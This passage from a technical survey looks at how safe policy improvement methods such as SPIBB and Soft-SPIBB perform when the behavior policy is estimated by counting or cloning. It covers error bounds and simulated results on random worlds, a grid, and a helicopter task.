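In the proof, the loss is at most G times the probability that the clone and the behavior policy disagree anywhere in a run. Both policies take the same actions until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever one is in control. An analyst can therefore measure it on the behavior policy's logged runs, and the unfamiliar states the clone may reach after its first mistake don't affect it.

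The example shows why the error per step shrinks as runs get longer. A clone with a 1% error per step gives each logged 100-step run a probability of 0.37, while the exact policy gives it a probability of 1. After 20 runs, the clone's likelihood is 0.37²⁰, or about two in a billion, so maximum likelihood will reject it in favor of the exact policy. With 20 runs of 10 steps, the clone's likelihood is 0.13, and maximum likelihood could easily fail to reject other candidates with the same error rate.

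For all deterministic policies on 50 states and 4 actions, log n_Π is 50·log 4, or about 69. With G = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls to 0.1 at around 5,800 trajectories. The average loss from counting is smaller. A counted baseline copies a deterministic policy exactly in every logged state, so it can err only in states that all N logged trajectories missed. If a state occurs in a share q of trajectories, the log misses it with probability (1−q)ᴺ. The probability that the log misses it and a new trajectory reaches it is q·(1−q)ᴺ, which never exceeds 1/(e·N). On average, a new trajectory therefore reaches an unlogged state with probability at most |S|/(e·N), which is 0.9% for 50 states and 2,000 logged trajectories.

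In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the loss did not grow with the horizon when the total reward was held to a fixed scale. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complex policy. Each clone had the same network architecture as the policy it copied, so the candidates included that policy by design.

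The set of candidates must also not grow with the horizon. If the behavior policy may follow a different rule at every time step, log n_Π is proportional to H. When each step can earn a reward of 1, G is also proportional to H, and the growth is quadratic again. An example would be doctors who treat the same recorded state differently on the first and fifth days, when the state does not include the day.

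### Behavior policies that choose at random

People rarely make the same choice every time the recorded state is the same. For such stochastic policies, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves a weaker bound whose main term is

√( 6 · σ² · D² )

The quantity σ² measures how much the return depends on π_b's random choices. At each step, the value of the action π_b chose may differ from the average value of its choices in that state. σ² is the sum of the squares of these differences over a run, averaged over runs. It is at most G². It is zero for a deterministic policy, and also for a doctor who picks at random between two equally good drugs. In both cases the gap shrinks roughly as 1/N. Otherwise it shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many.

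A better analysis cannot remove the square root, because the paper constructs problems in which any cloning algorithm, even one that can query the original decision maker, loses at least a constant times √(σ²/N) with probability at least 1/8. Any guarantee that covers all such problems with δ below 1/8 must therefore include a slack of this order. This settles part of the question that the 2020 theorem left open. A penalty proportional to 1/√N is the right form for the cloning gap when the behavior policy is stochastic, regardless of the flaws in the theorem's proof.

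Averaged over many logs, the loss from counting is smaller than this. In small finite problems it can shrink as 1/N, because the counted frequencies are unbiased and their errors partly cancel. Suppose one state has two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and π_b chooses each half the time. Averaged over all possible logs, the clone's return equals π_b's return of 0.5, so the expected loss is zero. But with 100 logged decisions, 18% of logs produce a clone whose return is 0.45 or less. Safe policy improvement is meant to guarantee a good result for nearly every log, so an experiment that reports only average returns can make an estimated baseline look safer than it is.

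Continuous actions, such as drug doses, also make cloning harder. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* cites results showing that a learner cannot imitate a deterministic policy by minimizing either the number of wrong actions or the logarithmic loss when actions are continuous and transitions are deterministic. SPIBB needs a finite set of actions anyway, so doses must be grouped into bins first.

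All these bounds compare the clone with the policy that produced the log, errors included. A hospital might instead want to match how its doctors would act without errors, but *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* shows that this is much harder. Once the share of erroneous actions exceeds roughly 1/H, the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with the horizon H, even if the learner knows the error rate and the pattern of the errors. With a 5% error rate, only 0.6% of 100-step runs contain no errors. The safety criterion avoids this difficulty because its baseline is the doctors' actual policy, not an error-free version of it.

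### When the true policy is not among the candidates

A table of action frequencies can represent every policy that depends only on the recorded state, but it needs an entry for each state-action pair. For stochastic policies, the bound on D² is therefore proportional to |S|·|A|/N, up to logarithmic factors. A model with ten adjustable weights would need far fewer trajectories, since its bound is proportional to 10/N, but it may be misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the doctors' actual policy. A table is also misspecified if the doctors' decisions depended on facts that nobody recorded.

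When none of the candidate policies matches the true behavior policy, cloning error can again compound over the run. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the clone with the best available candidate, whose squared Hellinger distance from the truth is ε². It gives examples in which the logarithmic loss selects a policy at a squared distance of order ε²·H, where H is the number of steps in a run, however large the dataset is. If ε² = 0.0001, the best candidate loses at most about 1% of the return range. In 100-step runs, the selected policy can be at a squared distance of order 0.01 and lose around 10%.

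Their upper bound multiplies ε² by H·log(W)/δ, where W is the largest ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under a candidate. The failure probability δ enters as 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05, whereas the bounds for a correct model contain only log(1/δ), which is about 3. The plain method cannot avoid either the 1/δ factor or the dependence on W. If some candidate assigns zero probability to an action that the behavior policy takes, W is infinite and the method can fail completely.

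Rohatgi and colleagues remove the 1/δ by training several clones on separate parts of the log and selecting among them with a more robust criterion. Their remedy for a large W can't be used here because it mixes the true probabilities of the logged actions into the loss, and those are unknown. The ρ-estimator keeps the squared distance within a constant factor of ε², but it requires an optimization that is impractical for large sets of policies. No method that adds up losses step by step can avoid the factor H, although the example that proves this has an exponentially small ε².

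A learner might try to match only the original policy's return instead of cloning the full policy. Viano and colleagues study learners that can represent the original policy's values but perhaps not its action probabilities. They show that the data such learners need from a fixed log alone must grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the policy set. This result applies to logs without rewards, but logs for safe policy improvement record rewards, so it does not rule out matching only the return in this setting.

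### A set of candidate policies instead of one

Each method so far uses a single estimate of the behavior policy and adds the estimate's error to the slack. The alternative is to keep every policy that could plausibly have produced the logged data.

Such a set can be built from likelihoods. A fixed candidate's likelihood ratio is the probability it gives to the logged actions divided by the probability π_b gives to them. Over repeated logs from π_b, this ratio averages at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds n_Π/δ′ in at most a fraction δ′/n_Π of logs. By a union bound over the n_Π candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ′, no candidate, including the clone, has a likelihood more than n_Π/δ′ times that of π_b. The set of all candidates whose likelihood is within this factor of the clone's therefore contains π_b with at least the same probability.

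In the four-action state with 20 logged decisions, the log is 3.7 times as likely under the counted estimate as under the true policy. If the set keeps every policy with at least a twentieth of the highest likelihood, it includes the true policy. (A real proof would need a lower cut-off because there are many candidates.) Within this set, the probability of action 4, which never occurred, could be anything from 0 to 14%. In a state with a single logged decision, the probability of the logged action could be anything from 5% to 100%.

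Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build their set around the clone. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, fits a clone and a transition model to expert demonstrations. It then keeps all policies whose distribution over runs, as simulated in the fitted model, is within a certain Hellinger distance of the clone's. The radius is

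α/√N + (β/√N) · ( 1 + √( H·(1 + 2α/(γ_min·√N)) ) )

with α² = 4·|S|·log(2|A|/δ) and β² = 4·|S|²·|A|·log(2NH/δ). The larger constant β comes from errors in the transition model. With 50 states, 4 actions, 20-step runs and δ = 0.05, the radius exceeds the largest possible Hellinger distance until the log has more than ten million runs. Up to that point the set excludes nothing.

The formula also depends on γ_min, the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert reaches any state-action pair at a given step. Nobody can read this number directly from a log, and a rare mistake by the expert makes it very small. For example, if the expert makes a medication error 5% of the time in a state that occurs in 1% of runs, γ_min is at most 0.0005. In addition, α allows only for the |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so a stochastic behavior policy would need a larger radius.

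BRIDGE uses its set to limit a later search, in which the algorithm learns people's preferences from their comparisons of pairs of runs. In four simulated tasks, it had lower regret than either the clone or preference learning alone. Macuglia and colleagues found the results sensitive to the set's radius. A large radius barely restricts the search, and a small one can exclude the best policy.

A safe improvement method would need a policy that satisfies the criterion against every candidate in the set, in every model that the data allow. The set contains π_b with high probability, so the slack would no longer include the cloning gap. But the new policy would have to match the best candidate, which may be much better than π_b. Petrik and colleagues' problem, which is already NP-hard with a known baseline, would become even harder. A method can instead use the average logged return to compare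 the new policy with π_b, which requires no set.

A set of candidate baselines cannot supply the probabilities that SPIBB freezes, because no policy can equal all the candidates at once. A method could instead impose Soft-SPIBB's budget against each candidate separately. When the baseline is known, some policy always stays within the budget, because copying the baseline uses none of it, but with several candidates there may be no policy that stays within the budget for all of them. This is most likely in states with one or two logged decisions, where the candidates differ most and the error terms are largest.

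*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) lets the policy stop in such cases. The method clones an expert for use in an environment with different transitions, where it has seen the expert's states but not the actions. The clone stops as soon as it disagrees with any of a small group of other policies that also fit the log. For stochastic policies, it stops when the accumulated Hellinger distance exceeds a budget. The guarantee covers the cost up to the stopping point. Someone else must then take over, and in a hospital that could be the doctor whose policy was unknown. The method aims only to imitate the expert, not to improve on it, and BRIDGE does not address safe policy improvement either.

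## Tests in small simulated worlds

The evidence on how well SPIBB works with an estimated baseline comes from simulations, because the bounds allow almost any result for logs of ordinary size. In a simulation, researchers know the behavior policy π_b exactly, so they can run SPIBB twice on the same log, once with π_b and once with an estimate π̂_b. They can also compute the true return of both resulting policies.

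Two studies, from 2020 and 2024, made this comparison in worlds with finitely many states, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. A third study, from 2026, used an estimated baseline in every run.

### Random worlds

In the 2020 study, Simão and colleagues generated random worlds with 50 states and 4 actions, where each state-action pair leads to at most four next states. A run ends with a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, the state hardest to reach from the start. They used logs of 10 to 2,000 trajectories and ran each setting on 250,000 random seeds. They took the count threshold (N∧ = 7) and the Soft-SPIBB budget (0.5) from earlier work with known baselines. They also searched for better values with the estimated baseline but found no significant differences.

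The behavior policies were also random, but their quality was fixed within each experiment. In the main experiment, their return was 90% of the way from the return of uniformly random moves to that of the optimal policy. In a second experiment, which Simão's thesis reports in full, it was 10% of the way.

To compare different worlds, the study converts each return into a score:

score(π) = ( ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ) / ( ρ(π*, M) − ρ(π_b, M) )

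Here π* is the optimal policy, which scores 1. The behavior policy scores 0, and a negative score means a policy does worse than this baseline. With the strong behavior policy, the denominator is small, so losses look large. A score of −1 still means a return 80% of the way from random to optimal, and random moves score −9. With the weak behavior policy, random moves score −0.11, so a policy no better than random still scores just below zero.

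With the strong behavior policy, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the counted baseline than with the true one, and so did Soft-SPIBB, which Simão and colleagues call surprising. The counted baseline on its own scored slightly below the behavior policy when the logs were small, but quickly caught up as they grew.

For small logs, however, the 1% quantile of the counted baseline was well below the behavior policy's score. SPIBB with that baseline did about as badly, as expected, because SPIBB mostly copies its baseline when data are scarce. At around 100 trajectories, the 1% quantile of SPIBB with the counted baseline was close to that of SPIBB with the true baseline. The paper plots these results but does not list the values.

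So 100 trajectories were roughly enough to make the estimate harmless in these worlds, far fewer than the 2020 theorem would require.

The seeds vary the world as well as the log, but the safety criterion concerns repeated logs from a single world. A method could therefore have a good 1% quantile over many worlds and still fail much more often than 1% of the time in a few of them.

### Planning without any baseline

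If nobody knows the behavior policy, a method that never uses it seems the natural choice. Simão and colleagues tested two. One was Basic RL, which follows the best policy in the estimated model without any constraint. The other was the reward-adjusted Markov decision process (RaMDP), which lowers the estimated reward of rarely logged pairs before planning:

R̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − κ/√N(s,a)

R̂(s,a) is the average logged reward, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 0.003, the reward for each visit to a state-action pair is reduced by 0.003 if the pair occurs once in the data and by 0.001 if it occurs nine times. Petrik and colleagues proposed the method without a proof of safety. Scholl and colleagues credit Laroche and colleagues with adding κ.

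The penalty is difficult to set. On the 25-cell grid described earlier, Laroche and colleagues found that RaMDP worked very well at κ = 0.003. At 0.002 or below it behaved like Basic RL, and at 0.004 or above it stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. They could find the right value because they could test policies in the true world, which someone with only a log can't do. Even at the best value, RaMDP had some catastrophic runs on small logs despite its high average performance.

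In the random worlds from the 2020 study, both methods reached fairly high averages with the strong behavior policy, but their 1% quantiles were often much worse than the counted baseline's, so imitating the logged decisions was safer than planning without regard to the behavior policy. Wienhöft and colleagues also found Basic RL unreliable. In all three of their test environments, the mean of its worst runs was significantly below the baseline for several log sizes.

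With the weak behavior policy, every method in the thesis reliably improved on the baseline, including the two that do not use it. In similar worlds with a weak baseline, Laroche and colleagues had found that RaMDP and Basic RL beat SPIBB in both safety and average performance, because SPIBB was too conservative when the logs were small. Estimating the baseline is therefore most useful when the behavior policy is good.

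### Why a noisy baseline can help

Simão and colleagues attribute the higher average to noise in the estimate. In some states, the counted baseline takes the best action more often than the behavior policy did, and in others less often. SPIBB can steer toward states where the error helps and away from states where it hurts, so the errors don't cancel out.

In a small example, each run starts in a state with two actions, one leading to state X and the other to state Y. In both X and Y, the behavior policy takes a good action with reward 1 half the time and a bad action with reward 0 otherwise. The log contains eight visits to each of these states, and SPIBB can shift probability only between actions that were each logged at least seven times in the same state. Eight visits are too few for two such actions, so SPIBB copies the estimated behavior policy in X and Y and can only choose which of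 them to visit.

With the true baseline, both routes return 0.5. With the counted one, X might have five good actions in eight and Y three, and SPIBB will pick X and earn 0.625. The results over all possible logs are:

| Policy | Average return | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB with the true baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counted baseline alone | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| SPIBB with the counted baseline | 0.60 | 0.25 |

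As in the random worlds, the average is higher and the 1% quantile is close to that of the counted baseline. In 13% of logs, the good action is in the minority in both states, which leaves SPIBB no good route to choose.

This explanation requires more than one well-observed route. If X were the only way forward, the average would return to 0.50 and the 1% quantile would drop to 0.125. Giving each action a fixed reward also makes the gain larger, because SPIBB can identify exactly which state has the favorable error. With random rewards, SPIBB would sometimes choose a state because of a few lucky rewards.

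The counted baseline also makes SPIBB freeze less probability, so noise is probably not the only cause. SPIBB freezes an action when its count is low, and a low count also means a low estimated probability. Suppose the behavior policy takes an action with probability 0.3, and the log contains 20 decisions in that state. With a threshold of 7, SPIBB freezes the action in 61% of logs. In those logs, the true baseline would freeze it at 0.3, but the counted baseline freezes it at 0.23 on average. The 0.07 difference goes to whichever well-observed action looks best.

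This should usually raise the average, because actions that a competent decision maker seldom takes tend to be poor. Laroche and colleagues gave a similar reason for the success of Π_≤b-SPIBB, the variant that may lower the probability of uncertain actions. That variant lost its advantage over Π_b-SPIBB when the logs came from random moves, which are no better than average.

Soft-SPIBB has no threshold, but it benefits in a similar way. Moving probability away from a rarely logged action uses a lot of its budget, and the counted baseline tends to put less probability on such actions to begin with.

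An experiment could separate the two effects by estimating the baseline from one half of the log and taking the counts for SPIBB from the other half. The estimate would be as noisy as any other from that much data, but a low count would no longer go with a low estimated probability. Any remaining gain would be due to steering. Simão and colleagues report no such test, and the thesis repeats their explanation.

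### A careless expert on a grid

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) reach a less favorable verdict in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*. GridWorld, their test environment, has 10 by 10 cells, four actions and random rewards. The agent must get from the bottom left corner to the top right. A move goes to the intended cell with probability 0.9, and otherwise the simulation substitutes a random action. The behavior policy is a "careless" expert that acts optimally except in a few cells, where it takes the worst action with probability 0.9.

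They drew 500 random datasets of 10 to 500 trajectories each and tried thresholds from 1 to 30. A threshold of 20 worked well for all the methods that use one. When they replaced the true behavior policy with an estimate, SPIBB's CVaR, the mean return of its worst runs, fell. Their own algorithm, which hands uncertain states back to the original decision maker, did better than SPIBB without knowing the behavior policy. They plot these results, too, without printing the values.

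### Whether the two studies disagree

| | Random worlds (2020) | GridWorld (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | 50 and 4 | 100 and 4 |
| Behavior policy | randomly generated, 90% of the way to optimal | optimal, except for a few cells with a 90% error rate |
| Trajectories | 10 to 2,000 | 10 to 500 |
| Count threshold | 7 | 20 |
| Repetitions | 250,000 | 500 |
| Measure of bad outcomes | 1% quantile | CVaR |

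The tests mostly agree about bad outcomes. Using an estimated baseline made SPIBB's worst results worse on the grid, and also in the random worlds when logs were small. The favorable 2020 result is for average performance, while the 2024 comparison uses CVaR. The same estimate can raise one measure and lower the other, as the example with X and Y shows. A higher average is therefore not a safety reason to prefer an estimate when the true policy is available.

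The measures of bad outcomes also differ. CVaR averages the runs in the tail, so a few very bad runs can lower it sharply without changing the quantile. It is also less precise here because the worst 1% of 500 datasets is only 5 runs, compared with 2,500 runs for the worst 1% of 250,000 seeds.

The higher threshold on the grid leaves SPIBB few chances to change the careless expert's policy. In most cells the expert always takes the same action, so the log contains no alternative that SPIBB could switch to. In the cells where the expert is careless, the other actions share a probability of 0.1. Even if one action has all of that probability, it takes about 200 visits to the cell for the action to occur 20 times. If runs seldom pass through the same cell twice, 100 trajectories are too few, and 500 are enough only if about 40% of them pass through the cell.

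Until then, SPIBB with the true baseline returns the expert's policy, and SPIBB with a counted baseline returns the clone. The test on the grid therefore compares an expert with its clone over most of the range of log sizes, and the clone can hardly outperform the expert. The expert's consistency also removes the choice of routes that made noise useful in the random worlds. A lower threshold might have narrowed the gap, since a careless cell would need only about 70 visits at a threshold of 7, but it would have risked more mistakes from unreliable estimates.

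The layout of the worlds probably also contributes. If Sharma and colleagues estimated the expert by counting (the description of the grid test does not name the estimator), the clone acts at random in every cell missing from the log, whereas the true expert would walk straight back toward the goal from most of these cells. Random moves on a grid can take a long time to reach a logged cell again. In a random world, the next states are spread across the whole state space, so an agent that leaves the logged states is likely to return to one within a step or two.

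In both studies, the log contains everything the behavior policy used to choose actions, which makes the policy easier to estimate. Neither study tests a case where decisions depend on unrecorded information, as a doctor's may.

### Restricting the estimated baseline to safe actions

An estimated baseline is most dangerous when it reproduces a rare mistake as if it were regular behavior. Galesloot and colleagues (2026) offer some protection against this with a shield, which removes actions judged too likely to end in an unsafe state. The user must specify the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible.

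1. For each possible transition, it computes an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence.
2. For each action, it assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and the best possible decisions afterwards, and computes the chance of failing to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state.
3. It forbids the action if this chance exceeds a limit, which is 20% in three of the benchmarks and 1% in the fourth. If every action in a state exceeds the limit, it keeps the least dangerous one and any that are nearly as good.

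The shield also changes the baseline that SPIBB falls back on, by moving the probability of forbidden actions to the allowed actions in equal shares. In the four-action state used earlier, suppose action 4 is the medication error and the only logged decision is that error. The counted baseline is then (0, 0, 0, 1). If the shield forbids action 4, the fallback becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). The uniform guess in an unlogged state changes in the same way. The shield does not correct estimation errors among the allowed actions.

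Unlike the 2020 theorem, the shield's safety guarantee doesn't depend on the baseline. It holds for any policy that takes only allowed actions, however poor the estimate π̂_b is. But it limits the risk of each action only if the best decisions follow, so the risk over a whole run can be higher. The guarantee of improvement still depends on the baseline, and improvement is now measured against the shielded baseline.

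Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs per experiment:

- random worlds with 50 states, five of them traps
- Wet Chicken, the boat near a waterfall
- Frozen Lake, a slippery 8-by-8 grid with holes
- the much larger Pacman game mentioned earlier, with two ghosts

The shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones when logs were small, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, but the difference mostly disappeared with large logs. The largest gain was in Pacman, where the ten worst shielded runs did better on average than the unshielded runs did overall, at every log size. On Frozen Lake, policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

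Part of this gain comes from extra information that the user supplies. In a random world with 800 possible transitions and the study's confidence level of 90%, the interval formula gives a margin of about 2.2/√N(s,a). After five observations the margin is still 0.98, so an interval covers nearly everything from 0 to 1. With a small log, the shield therefore depends mainly on the user specifying which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe, information that plain SPIBB lacks.

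The study has no comparison with the true baseline, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from repairing errors in the estimate. The behavior policies were dangerous, since in three of the benchmarks they mixed a heuristic or optimal policy half and half with random moves, so a shield would presumably help even if SPIBB knew them exactly. The shield also helped DUIPI, a method that lowers the value of uncertain actions and uses the baseline only as a starting point, which suggests that much of the benefit depends little on the frozen probabilities. Running SPIBB with the true baseline, with and without the shield, would show how much of the gain remains when there are no estimation errors to repair.

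## The helicopter test with cloned baselines

Counting actions works only if the same states recur. When a state consists of continuous measurements, such as position and speed, practically no state occurs twice, and a baseline estimated from counts would act at random almost everywhere. Simão and colleagues therefore also tested SPIBB with two cloned baselines on a simulated helicopter. They ran the same algorithms with the true behavior policy, so the comparison shows how much performance is lost by cloning.

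### The task

The helicopter flies in a square with sides of length 1. Its state consists of two coordinates and two velocities, each velocity between −1 and 1. It starts near the lower left corner with a random velocity and should reach the upper right corner. At every step the program chooses backward, zero or forward thrust in each dimension, which gives nine actions. Thrust changes a velocity by 0.1, and random noise disturbs both position and velocity.

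If a velocity leaves its range, the motor melts and the flight ends with a reward of −1. If the helicopter leaves the square, the flight ends with a reward that depends on its distance d from the target corner. Laroche and colleagues, who designed the task, give the formula

r = min( 10, max( −1, 1/d − 4 ) )

The final step gives a reward of 10 within a distance of about 0.07, zero at 0.25, and −1 at a third of the side length or more. Earlier steps give no reward.

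To create the behavior policy, the researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action, in the simulator. They stopped before it had converged and converted its values into probabilities that favor actions with higher estimated values. This policy has an average return of 2.27. For each algorithm, they generated 1,000 datasets of 3,000 logged steps and 1,000 of 10,000 steps. The world and the behavior policy stayed fixed, as the safety criterion assumes, whereas in the random worlds both changed with every run.

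### SPIBB without a table of states

SPIBB needs to know how often the log contains an action in a given state. For continuous states, Laroche and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count, which gives partial credit for similar states:

Ñ(s,a) = Σ_j max( 0, 1 − ‖s − s_j‖ / d₀ )

The sum runs over all logged steps j in which the behavior policy took action a, and ‖s − s_j‖ is the distance between states s and s_j. Nadjahi and colleagues used d₀ = 0.2 on this task, so a logged state 0.05 away from s adds 0.75 to the pseudo-count, and one 0.2 or more away adds nothing.

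A value network takes the place of the estimated model. For each logged step with reward r and next state s′, the training pushes the network's estimate Q toward the target

y = r + γ · [ Σ_uncertain π_b(a|s′)·Q(s′,a) + m(s′) · max_other Q(s′,a) ]

The sum covers the uncertain actions, and m(s′) is the total baseline probability of the other actions. The baseline therefore affects both the final policy's choices and the values the network learns. If a clone replaces π_b, an error in its action probabilities at one state also distorts the estimated values of the states that lead to that state.

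### The two clones

The neural clone is a classifier that predicts the logged action from the state. Simão and colleagues trained it with the logarithmic loss on 80% of the log and kept the version with the lowest loss on the other 20%. It has three hidden layers and nine outputs, nearly the same architecture as the network behind the behavior policy. This favors cloning because the classifier can represent the true policy almost exactly, which nobody could assume if the log recorded a doctor's decisions.

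The distance-based clone is analogous to a count-based one. It sets an action's probability to that action's share of the pseudo-counts in the state, Ñ(s,a)/Σ_a′ Ñ(s,a′), or to 1/9 if no logged state is close enough.

Averaging over neighboring states can blur important differences between them. At a velocity of 0.8, forward thrust is usually harmless, but at 0.95 it will probably melt the motor. With d₀ = 0.2 these two states count as neighbors, so the clone may copy the thrust from one to the other. More data from the same neighborhood would not remove this error. Consistent with this, the clone's average return rose only from 1.22 to 1.26 with the larger datasets, while the neural clone's rose from 1.47 to 1.88.

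### Results

The table gives the share of policies whose measured return was above the behavior policy's average, followed by the mean return and the 10% and 1% quantiles, each for datasets of 3,000 and 10,000 steps.

| Policy | Share, 3,000 | Share, 10,000 | Mean, 3,000 | Mean, 10,000 | 10% quantile, 3,000 | 10% quantile, 10,000 | 1% quantile, 3,000 | 1% quantile, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
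| Behavior policy | 0.499 | 0.499 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Neural clone | 0.002 | 0.032 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 1.06 | 1.57 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| Distance-based clone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 0.928 | 0.992 | 2.85 | 3.34 | 2.36 | 2.99 | 1.90 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, neural clone | 0.582 | 0.973 | 2.29 | 2.97 | 1.86 | 2.61 | 1.43 | 2.15 |
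| SPIBB, distance-based clone | 0.514 | 0.930 | 2.23 | 2.75 | 1.73 | 2.37 | 1.21 | 1.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 0.990 | 1.000 | 2.99 | 3.54 | 2.71 | 3.21 | 2.31 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural clone | 0.760 | 0.996 | 2.48 | 3.30 | 2.12 | 2.93 | 1.71 | 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB, distance-based clone | 0.785 | 0.980 | 2.66 | 3.45 | 2.11 | 2.93 | 1.51 | 2.09 |

The behavior policy is the same in every run, so the spread in its row is measurement noise from a limited number of test flights. The quantiles in that row fit a standard deviation of about 0.04. For SPIBB with the neural clone on small datasets, the standard deviation is about 0.34, so nearly all of that spread comes from differences in performance between the trained policies.

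Every algorithm combined with a clone had a lower mean than it did with the true baseline. In the random worlds, using the estimated baseline had slightly raised the mean. The estimate from counts also soon performed as well as the behavior policy in those worlds, but in the helicopter test both clones were clearly worse than the behavior policy even with 10,000 steps.

The methods that use no baseline did far worse on the small datasets. RaMDP, which penalizes rarely logged actions, averaged 0.37, and an unconstrained DQN averaged −0.77. With 10,000 steps, RaMDP's mean rose to 3.16, higher than SPIBB's with either cloned baseline, but its 1% quantile was only 0.23.

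### The slack and the failure probability

To meet the safety criterion with a failure probability of δ = 0.10, an algorithm needs a slack ζ equal to the behavior policy's mean return minus the algorithm's 10% quantile, or zero if the quantile is higher. On small datasets, SPIBB with the neural clone needs a slack of 2.27 − 1.86 = 0.41, or 18% of the behavior policy's mean return.

| Algorithm and baseline | 3,000 steps, δ = 0.10 | 3,000 steps, δ = 0.01 | 10,000 steps, δ = 0.10 | 10,000 steps, δ = 0.01 |
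|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| SPIBB, neural | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.12 |
| SPIBB, distance-based | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-SPIBB, distance-based | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.18 |

With zero slack, replacing the true baseline with the neural clone raises the failure probability on small datasets (3,000 steps) from 7% to 42% for SPIBB and from 1% to 24% for Soft-SPIBB. On large datasets (10,000 steps), it rises from 0.8% to 2.7% for SPIBB and from 0 to 0.4% for Soft-SPIBB. A user who accepts a 10% risk of failure therefore still needs no slack with a clone at 10,000 steps, although the margin above the behavior policy is smaller than with the true baseline. At 3,000 steps, the zero-slack guarantee holds at that risk level with the true baseline but fails with the clone.

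These measurements cover one task and one behavior policy, and the values for δ = 0.01 depend on about ten runs out of 1,000. They also reflect randomness in training. Laroche and colleagues found that an unconstrained DQN, trained repeatedly on a single helicopter dataset, produced very different policies depending on the random seed.

### What cloning loses and the improvement step wins back

The proof of the 2020 theorem splits the change in return into the loss from cloning and the gain over the clone. Here both parts can be measured by subtracting the means in the results table.

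| Baseline and log size | Lost by cloning | Gained by SPIBB | Net | Gained by Soft-SPIBB | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, 3,000 | 0 | 0.58 | +0.58 | 0.72 | +0.72 |
| Neural, 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 1.01 | +0.21 |
| Distance-based, 3,000 | 1.05 | 1.01 | −0.04 | 1.44 | +0.39 |
| True, 10,000 | 0 | 1.07 | +1.07 | 1.27 | +1.27 |
| Neural, 10,000 | 0.39 | 1.09 | +0.70 | 1.42 | +1.03 |
| Distance-based, 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.49 | +0.48 | 2.19 | +1.18 |

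On the small datasets, SPIBB barely recovers the performance lost in cloning. Its average of 2.29 is more than 50% higher than its clone's, but someone who saw only that average might conclude that the algorithm had learned nothing.

The gains are larger when the starting policy is worse, since some of a clone's mistakes are easy to correct. But on the large datasets, SPIBB improves on the neural clone by 1.09 and on the true baseline by 1.07, so almost all of the 0.39 lost in cloning remains in the final policy. With Soft-SPIBB and the distance-based clone, only 0.09 of the 1.01 lost in cloning remains.

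### Why the worse clone does well under Soft-SPIBB

The distance-based clone is a much weaker policy than the neural clone, yet Soft-SPIBB reaches a higher mean with the distance-based clone at both dataset sizes. Simão and colleagues conclude that Soft-SPIBB is much more tolerant of errors in the baseline, which describes the result but does not explain why the ranking of the clones reverses.

A likely reason is that this clone and Soft-SPIBB's budget use the same pseudo-counts. In Nadjahi and colleagues' version for this task, changing an action's probability uses an amount of the budget equal to the size of the change times 1/√Ñ(s,a). Suppose the pseudo-counts in a state add up to 20, and one action has a pseudo-count of only 0.05. The distance-based clone gives this action a probability of 0.0025, and removing it uses 0.0025 · 4.47 = 0.01 of the budget. If the neural clone gives the same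 action a probability of 5%, removing it uses 0.22, more than a third of the budget of 0.6 used for the large datasets. With the neural clone, Soft-SPIBB can therefore use up its budget removing actions for which the log has almost no evidence, or leave them in the policy. SPIBB has no such budget and must keep the clone's probability for these actions, even if it is wrong.

*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) provides some support for this explanation. Its algorithm, deep-SPIBB, uses Soft-SPIBB's budget with neural networks. By design, it computes an action's uncertainty from the clone, dividing the state's uncertainty by the square root of the action's cloned probability. On the Atari game Seaquest, this worked much better than a separate uncertainty estimate for each state and action.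 The paper does not test the algorithm on the helicopter. Running Soft-SPIBB there with the neural clone and an error term derived from that clone would show whether the explanation is correct.

The distance-based clone's advantage is also limited to the mean. Its 1% quantiles under Soft-SPIBB are lower than the neural clone's, 1.51 against 1.71 and 2.09 against 2.47. A looser constraint could explain both the higher mean and the lower quantiles, because it allows more of the value network's good changes and more of its errors. On small datasets, the shares of successful policies, 0.785 and 0.760, are too close to separate the clones with 1,000 runs each. The neural clone is the better choice for a user who cares about the worst 1% of logs.

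### No theorem, and thresholds chosen in the simulator

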